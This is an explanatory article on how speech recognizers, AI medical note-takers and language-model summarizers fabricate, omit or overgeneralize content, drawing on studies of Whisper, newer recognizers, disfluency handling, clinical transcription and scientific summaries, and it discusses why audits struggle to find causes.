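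Skipping the encoder's last layer ruined both transcripts. The recognizer without the text component wrote garbled fragments such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter," and the other mostly repeated itself. The researchers also skipped middle layers, which did little damage, and disabled the text component. A language model judged 354 outputs from all these interventions and found no fluent fabrications.

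Sayed and colleagues conclude that fluent fabrication occurs only when the audio no longer adequately controls the output, but that this loss of control doesn't always lead to fluent fabrication. Their experiment supports the second claim. The first follows from their definitions, because they define fluent fabrication as one kind of inadequately controlled output.

Fluent fabrications were rare without any disruption. In one, a remark about birds that still look like a dinosaur became "other things about her that look like a diamond sword." The recognizer with the text component produced an estimated 36 fabrications in roughly 10,000 recordings, based on the outputs the judge checked. The judge found only one from the other recognizer. This difference would fit the idea that text prediction supplies the fluency, but most of the 36 are extrapolated from two cases, and the recognizers also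 had different training data.

Whisper's decoder is a much more capable text generator than either recognizer's text component, so the same disruption might produce fluent sentences in Whisper. This experiment didn't test that.

### Newer recognizers

Many newer recognizers are built on general-purpose language models, which predict text even better. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recognizers on difficult recordings of real people, including very short remarks and speech that the researchers had cut off mid-sentence or mid-word. They measured fabrication using Atwany and colleagues' method. The table gives the English results for four of the recognizers.

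| Recognizer | Fabrication, short remarks | Fabrication, cut-off speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 20.5% | 12.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 21.4% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.3% | 6.7% |
| Scribe V1 | 38.5% | 10.9% |

The newer systems were not consistently better than Whisper. When speech is cut off, a recognizer may add a plausible ending, which is dangerous if the words are a command. Tay and colleagues give the example of "delete" becoming "delete all". People who transcribed samples from the benchmark had an average error rate of 4.7%, so most of the speech was intelligible.

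The rates for short remarks probably overstate invention. If someone says only "stop" and the recognizer outputs "shop," one misheard word changes the entire meaning, and a judge comparing the texts could call that a fabrication. All four systems also date from 2025 or earlier.

*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that when given recordings of only noise, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25% of clips and Funasr-ASR for 29%. The paper's own system, trained to recognize uncertain audio, did so for 4.5%.

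Language models also introduce new kinds of error into speech recognition. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes recognizers that translate speech when they should transcribe it, or carry out a spoken instruction instead of writing it down. If a speaker in a meeting says "list three reasons to close the bridge," such a system might replace those words with a fluent, sensible list of reasons that the speaker never gave.

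### Deliberate tidying

Many transcription services leave out "um" and false starts on purpose to make the text easier to read, so not every difference between speech and transcript is a failure. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, tested how well five services could keep such details when asked to, using recordings of 22 non-native speakers telling the same story.

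McGuire counted fillers ("um" and "uh"), exact repetitions ("the the") and revisions, in which the speaker starts again with different words. For revisions, the table shows how accurately the service transcribed the whole passage.

| Service | Fillers written (157 spoken) | Repetitions kept (of 40) | Accuracy on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RevAI | 152 | 32 | 81.0% |
| Deepgram | 112 | 31 | 80.9% |
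| Whisper large-v3 | 64 | 25 | 80.5% |
| Speechmatics | 132 | 26 | 77.4% |
| AssemblyAI | 155 | 9 | 60.8% |

AssemblyAI's transcripts contained nearly as many fillers as the speakers had said, though some included fillers that no one had spoken. It dropped most repetitions and did worst on revisions. A transcript full of "um" looks verbatim, so a reader might not suspect that anything is missing. Yet revisions can matter much more than fillers, as they did for the hesitant witness in the first section.

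Tidying also distorts accuracy scores. McGuire compared RevAI's output with a verbatim transcript, so omitted disfluencies counted as errors. RevAI's error rate on these recordings was 10.3% when it left disfluencies out and 6.3% when it kept them. A service can therefore score poorly because it got the speaker's words wrong or because it edited them as its customers wanted.

Whisper has no setting for keeping fillers, but users can give it a short text as a prompt. McGuire tried this to make transcripts more faithful, but the prompts made Whisper invent speech. With the prompt "um, uh," it added "and they are not going to pick the right suitcase" to one story, and with "include filler words um uh," it ended another with a YouTube-style farewell. Adding words from the story to the prompt lowered the error rate from 14.2% to 9.0%, though some small fabrications remained.

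### Correction and medical notes

A second program can correct a speech recognizer's transcript, often without access to the audio. In that case it can only guess from the text what was said, and a guess that reads well may make the original error harder to notice.

*Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* distinguishes errors that obviously change the meaning from those that do so less visibly. Any dentist would stop and check the phrase "measly angulated", but not "upper left canine" written in place of "upper right canine", which could lead to treatment of the wrong tooth. Every system the researchers tested made clinically significant mistakes, including wrong diagnoses and patient instructions. They worry that clinicians will trust a transcript too much once automatic correction has given it nearly perfect grammar and formatting.

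The correction step may not have introduced the wrong tooth into the record. A program that changed "measly" to "mesially" but did not change the word "left" would have made the record more accurate but harder to check, because there would no longer be an obvious error next to the remaining one.

Staying faithful is harder when the speaker has a language disorder. *Reconstructing impaired language using generative AI for people with aphasia* tested whether language models could rebuild the sentences that speakers had intended. The models were less accurate when speakers had substituted one word for another or used made-up words. A fluent reconstruction can help someone communicate, but it may attribute to them something they didn't mean, so they need a chance to confirm it.

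Many doctors now use AI note-takers, which record a consultation, transcribe it and use a language model to turn the transcript into a medical note. An error can enter when the tool transcribes the speech or when it writes the note.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested the note-writing step. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in notes that language models had written from consultation transcripts. They found fabrications in 1.47% of these sentences, and 3.45% of the transcript sentences contained something that the notes wrongly left out. They rated 44% of the fabrications and about 17% of the omissions as major, meaning that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody caught it.

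Omissions were therefore more common, but each fabrication was more likely to be serious. The study came from Tortus, which sells a note-taking tool, and tested 18 combinations of prompts and procedures rather than notes from patients' records. It also started from transcripts, so it would not have caught earlier speech recognition errors, such as a wrong tooth.

### Summaries that claim too much

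A summary can mislead without inventing a name or a number. If a paper reports that a drug reduced pain in the 40 adults who took it, the summary "The drug reduces pain" is shorter and smoother, but it extends the finding to everyone.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

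Peters and Chin-Yee found that models told to avoid inaccuracies were about twice as likely to overgeneralize as models simply asked for a summary. Zahraei and colleagues found that summaries were often more faithful when models were told to report only what the document states. The difference between the instructions may explain the different results, since a general request for accuracy doesn't tell a model to keep the number of patients or the past tense. Such a request might also encourage a more authoritative style, though this is a guess.

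A broader claim is not always a serious error. Scientists often write "the drug reduces pain" in their own conclusions, and specialists know to look for the study's limits. A patient who reads only the summary is less likely to look for them.

Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models tended to overgeneralize more than older ones. We would expect this if raters had rewarded confident, readable summaries. But newer models also differ in their size, data and instructions, and the study did not vary these separately.

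### Why audits seldom reveal the cause

Comparisons of finished products also make it hard to tell what caused a difference. Koenecke and colleagues found no fabrications from Whisper's competitors and suggested that Whisper's came from OpenAI's reliance on language modeling. But the competitors may also have used different training recordings or removed silence before transcribing. When Whisper improved in late 2023, outsiders could measure the change but couldn't tell how much came from the model and how much from the software around it.

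Whisper shows that a model can fabricate text without preference training. OpenAI trained it to imitate the transcripts attached to 680,000 hours of audio, many of them of uneven quality. Raters didn't have to prefer phrases such as "thanks for watching" to a blank transcript for the model to produce them. Its decoder is good at predicting text, which makes the output fluent. That skill, captions that didn't match the sound and too few silent examples are enough to explain much of its behavior.

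An auditor examining an error by a medical note-taking tool would first have to find the step that introduced it. If the speaker says "right canine" in the recording and the transcript has "left," the speech recognizer made the error. If the transcript is correct and the note is wrong, the model that wrote the note made it. An auditor who has only the finished note can't tell which step failed, and would need the recording or another record of the visit to detect the error at all.

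Even after finding the step that caused an error, a vendor still wouldn't know which part of that model's training was responsible. The vendor could test whether rewarding readable notes contributed by training the model with and without that reward and having clinicians check both sets of notes against the same recordings.
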